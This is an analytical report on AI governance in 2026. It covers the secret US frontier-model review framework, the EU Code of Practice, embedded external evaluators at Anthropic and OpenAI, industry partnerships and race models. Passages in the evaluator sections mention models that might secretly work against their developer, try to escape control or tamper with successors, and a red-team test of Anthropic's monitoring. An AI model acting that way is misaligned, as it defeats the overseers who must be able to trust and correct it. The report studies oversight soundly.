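Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson invited business leaders to lunch at the White House to discuss AI. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) obtained a list of 31 people who had accepted. Their article, *Full list of attendees at White House AI lunch*, names 19 people from business and ten officials. The other two may be the hosts.

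The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were on the list, along with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk, and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos. Most of the other business guests ran chip or software companies, and three were investors, including Sacks. Nobody on the list came from a nonprofit, a union, a university or a small AI developer.

The guests' recent safety records don't seem to have mattered. The lunch followed a weekend of headlines about AI agents getting into outside systems without permission, but Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, expected the visiting executives to be "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded". Isenstadt and Curi expected few specifics on regulation, so the main benefit was probably access to the president and his cabinet. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, already had such access. Despite his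 company's dispute with the Pentagon, he had dined privately with Trump two days earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests*.

| Body or event | Who chose | AI developers represented | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security board, 2024–25 | The secretary | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Meta, xAI |
| UN advisory body, 2023–24 | The Secretary-General, after an open call | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Anthropic, Meta |
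| President's science council, first 13 members, 2026 | The president | Google, Meta, Nvidia | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| White House lunch, September 2026 | The president and the Speaker | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (through Musk) | Smaller developers |

### How the US review framework came about

The government's plans to review new models grew out of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Officials soon briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early ideas, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a draft executive order in May asked companies to share models at least 90 days before public release.

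Several companies planned to send executives to the signing on 21 May, but Trump called off the event. He told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to PBS. The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* says the cancellation reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology leaders.

Trump signed a milder order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered.

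The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it, a company can:

- ask the government whether a model it is developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- help choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than that. Press reports often describe them instead as a wait before public release. The order also says it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models.

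### What companies heard on 4 August

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia went to the White House on 4 August to go through the framework. The Office of the National Cyber Director hosted them, according to The Information.

Accounts differ on which other companies took part in the White House's discussions of its AI framework. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) mentions "a variety of smaller companies". *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), on the Chinese business news site Yicai, puts the total at more than ten. But *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source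 who said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) refers to "meetings", so some smaller companies may have attended one and missed another.

People briefed on the meetings described the terms to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither phrase clearly. During the review, the models stay in high-security storage, detailed logs record who uses them, and employees have limited access. Nolan infers that a company's staff might have to stop or reduce their use of a new model while the government examines it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models, and they asked for models as close to release as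 possible.

Sources told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to take part in the government review, while Meta and Musk's SpaceX might not (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The review is voluntary, but "have to" is accurate in practice, since Ramkumar reports that executives thought it risky to bypass the review, especially if someone later raised safety concerns.

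In June they had seen the Commerce Department apply export controls to Anthropic's newest models, taking the models off the market, and OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that a programme is voluntary in name only when the government punishes companies that don't comply. The centre is left-leaning and often criticises Trump, but Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also described the framework to Nolan as a "de facto licensing regime".

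### What the government has kept secret

The framework is not public, and the threshold for covered models is classified. Officials have not said who the trusted partners are or whether a foreign government could be one. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Britain's testing institute, for one, depends on such access.

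Twenty-eight groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump in September to publish the White House AI framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs".

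Allen (2026) announced in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the records. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the official index, which lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that officials refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

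Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a company that knew exactly how the government tested for hacking ability could train a model to score just below the threshold. But that risk would not justify hiding the rules on timing, confidentiality or staff access, and the letter would let officials withhold the sensitive parts.

### Why open-weight models appear to be outside the framework

The framework reportedly covers only closed models and says that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said the vetting would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models did not yet match those products, which explains why officials might not worry about them now. But a capability threshold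 would have left out the weaker open models anyway, without a separate exemption.

Politics probably explains more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than competition from Chinese models. The framework also relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, which Chinese developers have little reason to seek. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said the framework was never going to be the right tool for models like Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that officials were handling restrictions on Chinese models separately.

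The exemption has a drawback for safety, because a review before release is more useful for a dangerous open-weight model than for an equally dangerous closed one. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can withdraw the model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

### Early knowledge

A company that knows the terms can arrange secure storage, plan for its staff to lose access to the new model and avoid promising customers a date it can't meet. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies wanted to know early whether models in development were likely to be covered. A company that missed the briefing can still ask the government about its own model, but it won't know the terms it might be accepting.

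*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports the coalition's complaint that companies outside the briefing have to work without knowing what the framework says. Most of them don't need the details yet, because their models are open or well below the frontier. The secrecy mainly hurts closed developers that are approaching the threshold and weren't invited. There may be only a few, but they are the companies most likely to challenge the leaders. The government could easily end this advantage by publishing the seven-page framework.

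### Rules shaped to a company's own practice

Companies that help write a rule can fit it to their existing practices, which leaves their rivals with more to change. The first executives officials briefed in April came from the three companies now most likely to face review. The review period then fell from at least 90 days to at most 30.

Trump's stated reason for the change was competition with China. If lobbying caused it, that is evidence that the leading companies have influence, but not that they are entrenching themselves. To do that, they would need a rule that burdened others more than themselves, and this one mostly does not apply to others. A shorter review helps only the companies that go through it and does not directly harm their smaller rivals.

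The large companies also wanted different things. According to 高, Anthropic wanted mandatory tests and supported letting the government block dangerous models. OpenAI wanted federal standards to replace state laws. Google proposed an independent, industry-backed body to check companies' voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early restrictions on open models. The framework comes closest to the position of Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nvidia's staff took part in the August meetings, and Huang had met Trump and the commerce secretary the week before.

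Nobody has shown that Huang's visit changed the text. If it did, the clearest case of influence involved Nvidia, a very large company that sells chips to most AI developers and benefits when many of them can compete. The exemption that suits Nvidia also helps small companies that release open models, so a company can use special access in a way that makes the market more competitive.

### Fixed costs

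Some costs of a review, such as secure storage and staff to deal with officials, are about the same for companies of any size. Suppose these total $3 million per model. A large developer expects its new model to bring in an extra $200 million a month, and a small developer expects $2 million. A 30-day review also costs each developer a month of those sales.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
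|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of the review | $3 million | $3 million |
| Sales lost during 30 days | $200 million | $2 million |
| Total | $203 million | $5 million |
| Fixed cost as a share of a month's new sales | 1.5% | 150% |

The large developer loses far more money, but the small one has a harder time paying. If every company had to undergo the review, the fixed cost could drive small companies out of the market, as critics of regulation often warn.

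The American framework seems to have the opposite effect so far. Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it, so the small developer in this example would pay nothing and the large one would still lose $203 million. The large developer's rivals would also get a month to catch up. Officials want nearly finished models, so a company can't do much of the review during development, and the delay may be longer than it looks. Leading developers also use their own models to write code and do research, and the limits on staff access could slow that work.

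A small closed developer would face the fixed cost as soon as its model became good enough to be covered. It could then pay, keep its model below the threshold if it could find out what the threshold was, or release the weights and avoid the review. The framework therefore gives companies near the frontier a reason to release their weights, regardless of the effect on safety.

### A "government-approved" label

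Nolan reports that smaller and open-source developers worry the framework could entrench "government-approved" closed models, and some people argue that it may push customers towards those models. Being exempt could then hurt a company that makes open models, since it might have no way to earn the same approval. Companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to.

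The June order gives this worry some basis. It tells federal agencies to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A company whose model is covered may find it easier to reach these customers. The trusted partners will also use a covered model before most buyers can try it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that the developer and the government choose these partners together. A developer could therefore propose organisations it hopes to keep as customers.

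However, the order doesn't create a certificate or a public register of reviewed models. Buyers may also not find out that a model is covered until the government delays or restricts it, which is unlikely to attract them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the exemption could instead help Chinese open-source companies. Both predictions might be right about different buyers. A bank that answers to regulators may well pay more for a reviewed model, while a start-up that mainly wants a cheap one probably won't.

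The Center for American Progress also warns that a president could secretly hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. That would favour one leading company over another rather than large companies over small ones. Because the rules are unpublished, outsiders would find it very hard to tell favouritism from a genuine security decision.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union has dealt with many of the same companies through a public document. In July 2025 the European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of tasks. The code gives companies that supply such models one way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

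Any provider may sign the code. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law and prove their compliance in another way.

| | US review framework | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Secret | Public |
| Who can join | Companies with covered closed models | Any provider of a general-purpose model |
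| Threshold for the strictest rules | Classified | Published in the AI Act |
| Open-weight models | Apparently outside | Inside if they pose systemic risk |
| Benefit of taking part | Government goodwill, and perhaps access to customers | A recognised way to show compliance with the law |

The safety chapter applies only to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The law firm Cooley's guide *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) also contrasts the classified American test with the EU's public criteria. A growing European company can work out for itself how close it is to the threshold and what it would have to do next. The code also lets smaller providers comply in simpler ways, which reduces the fixed-cost problem.

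The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It also included much smaller European companies, such as Aleph Alpha in Germany and Pleias in France. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

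Mistral, which had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, signed the code. Under the code, a company whose model poses systemic risk must write such a framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office, but it may not have to publish it in full. Mistral could therefore meet its European duty without showing its framework to outsiders, who also cannot see much of the other evidence about whether companies follow the code's published rules.

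Industry's role in writing the code also caused a dispute. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that model providers had privileged access. The experts had held separate workshops with the providers, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings.

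Such workshops can be justified because developers know things about testing their models that few others do. The companies didn't get everything they wanted, as Meta's refusal shows, while organisations of authors and publishers thought the copyright chapter was too weak. The complaint about unequal access still seems fair. But unlike the American companies left out of the August briefing, critics could compare the drafts the Commission published, see which requirements had become weaker and object before the final version.

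### Is there any sign of an effect on the market?

Reporters and critics have described the American framework's likely effects without giving sales or market-share figures, so the case that it entrenches the leading companies still rests on plausible arguments. The framework was only four months old at the start of December 2026, and even a clear rise in those companies' sales over that period might come from better models or lower prices.

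Researchers could test whether a label has an effect by comparing buyers that care about government approval, such as banks and utilities, with buyers that mostly don't. If the banks and utilities moved from open to closed models faster after August 2026, and the other buyers did not, the label probably had an effect. Researchers could also check whether small closed developers near the frontier began to release their weights, or to launch later than planned.

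The measurable setbacks so far come from the government's actions before the framework existed, and they affected the leading companies. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group on 26 June and launched it broadly on 9 July, so the government's request delayed the full launch by about two weeks. Anthropic had to withdraw two models it was already selling.

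## What do partnerships with nonprofits, unions and churches confer?

An outside group that works with an AI company usually gets access or money, and the company gets scrutiny, users or a good reputation. Groups that test models have had the most access, and they have published criticisms that the companies had left out of their own reports. But the companies still decide much of what the public may read. The union, child-safety and church partnerships described here don't involve testing models, and none seems to have required the company to have a good safety record.

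### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He promised that Anthropic would do this without waiting for rivals. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with a team from METR, the nonprofit that also keeps the list of safety frameworks.

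Six METR employees now have desks and company equipment at Anthropic, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks, though those examiners work for a regulator that can penalise the bank, and METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

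Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories defined in advance, and it decides what belongs in them, but it cannot veto METR's findings. METR may tell readers that Anthropic had information removed and whether the conclusions depended on it.

METR used that right in its first results, on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable aim both for a company worried about racing and for one protecting its lead. Readers can't tell which motive mattered more because they can't see what Anthropic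 removed.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that the gain from AI was significant but that its research was "not yet" twice as fast. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. Without access, nobody outside the company would have known how close to two the estimate was.

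Anthropic's other evaluators include SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, which will place staff inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic has written that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially, and that it would prefer the money to come from governments or a pool of companies, though neither source exists yet.

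METR is more financially independent of AI developers. It raises its money mainly from donors and has not charged developers for evaluations in the past, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI matched Amodei's promise of employee-level access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. Each assessor's agreement covers a narrower subject than METR's work at Anthropic.

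| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with access set by topic |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, and no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
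| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask the assessors to redact confidential information and delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of its terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns in conversation, such as an engineer's remark that a safety monitor was off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate proof. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

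Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published the fullest account of its terms. It writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, including unpublishable findings on internal models. The public knows least about those models and therefore has to rely on the committee for them.

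Transluce says its access is not "employee-like", and critics have said the same of the whole programme. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work. He also noted a report that Goodfire had turned down a takeover by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests that the company values its independence.

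The limits have already caused trouble. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm answer. Apollo was at least able to complain, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called Apollo's right to explain its limits in public essential to the deal.

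### Developers without embedded evaluators

Google and Meta took part in a shorter METR exercise, along with Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a month in which the four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning. METR reported that, apart from a few exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. The same was not true of the deeper study at Anthropic in the autumn. Evaluators who see more of a company's confidential information may have to leave more out of their reports.

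Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the main Chinese developers do not appear to have outside evaluators embedded on terms like Anthropic's or OpenAI's. More developers may accept them, because companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI currently have the most outside scrutiny, and they also scored highest for keeping their 2023 White House commitments. This could easily be a selection effect, so it is not evidence that evaluators made either company more careful.

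Accepting an evaluator can still signal that a company is careful, because a careless company has more to fear from an outsider reading its internal records. The signal weakens if the company can remove whatever embarrasses it, since a careless company would then risk little by accepting. METR's right to say that redactions affected its conclusions preserves some of that risk.

### The teachers' union and its academy

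The American Federation of Teachers, a union with about 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction in July 2025. Microsoft pledged $12.5 million over five years. OpenAI pledged $10 million over the same period, $2 million of it in technical help, and Anthropic gave $500,000 for the first year. The academy, based in Manhattan, offers members free training and aims to reach 400,000 teachers in five years.

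The union got money it would have struggled to find elsewhere and some influence over how its members learn about AI. The companies got an introduction to teachers, and through them to schools. If the academy reaches its target, the $23 million will come to about $58 a teacher, which is cheap for a company that hopes to sell to school districts. Anthropic paid about 2% of the total and appeared in the announcement beside companies that had promised at least 20 times as much, though its gift covered only one year.

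The union does not appear to have made safety practice a condition of partnership. It presented the three companies as funders and partners, and did not ask them to publish a safety framework or pass a test first. Google, which sells a great deal to schools, was not a founding funder, and the union gave no safety reason for its absence. The union had not assessed whether ChatGPT or Claude was safe to use in a classroom, though a teacher might reasonably take the partnership as approval of them.

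An earlier labour agreement gave unions a more specific commitment. The AFL-CIO, the confederation to which the teachers' union belongs, signed the protest letter about the Bletchley summit in October 2023 and announced a partnership with Microsoft six weeks later. Microsoft promised to listen to workers about AI and to stay neutral when certain employees tried to form a union. Unions could check whether Microsoft stayed neutral because they would be organising those employees.

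### Child safety

In April 2024 ten companies endorsed child-safety principles written with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, test models for child-safety risks before release, and publish their progress.

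The two nonprofits did not limit the pledge to companies with good records. Four months earlier, Stanford researchers had found abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of image links used to train early versions of Stability AI's image generator. Civitai ran a site where people shared image models, including some used to make sexual pictures of real people. There is a good argument for including both companies, because they had more to fix than Anthropic, which made no image generator. But a parent who saw the ten names would learn little about which company was safest.

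Thorn also sells technology companies software that detects abuse material. The software may do more good than the pledge, but selling it means that some of the companies Thorn might criticise are also its customers.

Mistral signed this pledge and, a month later, the one in Seoul, but it missed the Seoul pledge's deadline for a safety framework. A small company may find it easier to filter training data than to write a policy on catastrophic risk, or it may just find it easier to sign pledges than to carry them out.

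### The Vatican

The Vatican began working with AI companies earlier than most governments. In February 2020, Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body. The Rome Call has six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, joined in April 2024. The signatories did not have to let anyone inspect their systems, and any company could honestly say it supported the principles.

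The companies gained what Suchman would call moral legitimacy from an institution with more than a billion followers. The church gained a chance to be heard by executives, and it also spoke to others without asking them to sign. A conference on AI and ethics in Rome and at the Vatican in June 2025 drew people from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Pope Leo XIV then devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. An encyclical is a letter of church teaching that companies cannot sign, so the church can use it to tell Catholics what to expect of AI developers without vouching for any of them. The Rome Call, which companies could sign, did vouch for its signatories to some extent.

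| Partnership | What the outside group receives | What companies receive | Was safety practice a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Deep access, and a right to publish subject to redaction | Scrutiny, and credit for accepting it | No, but METR examines it |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Access to selected models and records | Scrutiny, technical help and credit | No, but the assessors examine parts of it |
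| Teachers' academy | $23 million in money and services | A good name and possible users | None stated |
| Child-safety principles | Promises, and reports on progress | A good name and expert advice | Only a promise about future conduct |
| Rome Call | Support for the church's principles | Moral standing | Only a promise about future conduct |

### The November 2026 statement against Anthropic

Groups that can improve a company's reputation can also try to damage it. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public.

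Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, gives the center's grounds, saying that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The dropped promise is a matter of record. Whether lobbying against a particular bill weakens safety depends on what the bill would have done.

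The signatories disagree about much else in AI. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Holly Elmore and Joep Meindertsma of the PauseAI movement signed, and so did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. *AISN #86*, an issue of the center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), counted more than 1,000 names by 24 November. This range makes it harder to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction, but people can sign the same sentence for different reasons. An advocate of open-weight models may mainly object to Anthropic's lobbying, while a supporter of a pause may object to AI development as a whole.

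Some signatories have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which has been in early talks to evaluate Anthropic's models. These interests don't make the charges false, and Wolf's signature could be awkward for his company.

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also signed, four months after their institute's index ranked Anthropic first. Their signatures are compatible with that ranking, since Anthropic came first with only a C+. But a customer who read only the statement might switch to a developer with a lower grade. The organisers wrote that they singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". They were judging its conduct against its claims, and a careless rival that had never claimed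 to be safe would do better by that standard.

If this kind of criticism makes developers lose standing when they break a promise, their promises become more informative. But if they lose more standing than rivals that promised nothing, some may promise less. Criticising those rivals too, by name and for specific failures, would make this less likely.

Anthropic had already explained why it dropped the promise to pause, and Amodei had called in September for the whole industry to slow down. But a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race until they do, which is close to what the signatories allege.

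The statement did not stop the share sale. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest listing ever. Investors had only a day to react, and nobody knows what they would have paid without the statement. The statement could still affect recruits or customers over a longer period.

### Should safety advocates work with AI laboratories?

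Supporters of working with laboratories argue that outsiders miss problems that are visible only from inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, in the past, evaluators tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. By then the company may have used it internally for months, and the model could already have tried to escape control or tamper with its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as monitoring every copy of a model. Apollo argues that final testing could not have caught one recent incident involving Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

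METR's work provides the best evidence on this side. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crudely worded, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could see the difference. Separately, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, which Anthropic could then fix before a real attacker or a misbehaving model found them.

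Opponents reply that these are small gains in exchange for a valuable endorsement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that some of those employees have desks in the building where it works. Gyges notes that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. On this view, a company that calls METR a check can delay a real one, such as an inspector with legal powers.

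METR has never claimed that much. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight". The risk is that officials and investors hear the company's description more often than the evaluator's.

Both sides can find some evidence in the history of OpenAI's board. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI risk, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined the board. Critics have long argued that this lent respectability to a company that went on to speed up the race. Supporters could say that it gave people worried about safety real power, and in November 2023 the board dismissed Altman. But staff and investors sided with him, and he returned within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to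 remove him, left the board. Embedded evaluators have much less formal power than those directors had.

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Evaluators therefore have no agreed standard to check a company against, and adding independent evaluators would not solve this. Cotra therefore thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, and wants companies to publish the evidence so that many people can debate it. By that measure, METR's November assessment was only a partial success, because readers got its conclusions without most of the evidence.

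Neither supporters nor opponents of giving evaluators access have yet shown the effect they care about most. Supporters can cite evaluators who corrected a report or found a flaw, but no public case where an embedded evaluator's objection delayed a model. Opponents have not shown that Anthropic or OpenAI would have moved more slowly, or raised less money, without the evaluators. The case for access looks stronger when the group can publish its criticisms, takes no money from the company and is willing to leave. It looks weak when the group only lends its name.

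Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them and what they should be able to see. If a law guaranteed evaluators access, they could criticise a company without risking losing that access, and companies could no longer present letting them in as unusually virtuous.

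## What do models and experiments say about rewarding safe developers in a race?

Researchers can't run a controlled experiment on how summit invitations affect the AI industry, so they have built mathematical models of simplified races and worked out when careful developers would do well in them. Two of these researchers also paid volunteers to play such a race. The models support rewarding safe conduct, provided that whoever gives the reward can tell safe developers from unsafe ones. Rewarding whichever developer is ahead would probably make racing worse.

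The Anh Han of Teesside University co-wrote all six of the studies behind these results, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, helped to fund each of them. The studies share many assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent teams would be.

### The two-developer race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, imagine two developers competing to be first to some very valuable AI system. The rules are simple:

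- A safe developer moves at speed 1 and pays a cost c in every round for its safety work.
- An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed s, which is greater than 1.
- In each round, the two share a small market benefit b in proportion to their speeds.
- A safe developer needs W rounds on average to finish, and an unsafe one needs W/s. The first to finish takes a large prize B, and two that finish together split it.
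- An unsafe winner suffers a setback with probability p and loses everything it has earned.

In the paper's main example, c is 1, b is 4, W is 100 and B is 10,000. The prize is then worth 100 per round, so b and c hardly matter. Leaving them out gives four payoffs per round, shown here as multiples of B/W.

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
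| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

When two safe developers race, they split the prize. A safe developer always loses to an unsafe one, which finishes in fewer rounds. The prize is therefore worth s times as much per round to the unsafe winner, but the winner keeps it only with probability 1 − p.

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which rearranges to p > 1 − 1/s.

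Even so, developers may not choose to be safe. The model has many developers, and each tends to copy others that earn more. Safe conduct spreads more easily than unsafe conduct if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Adding up each row of the table gives the condition 1/2 + 0 > (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a developer one and a half times as fast, s is 1.5 and the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78.

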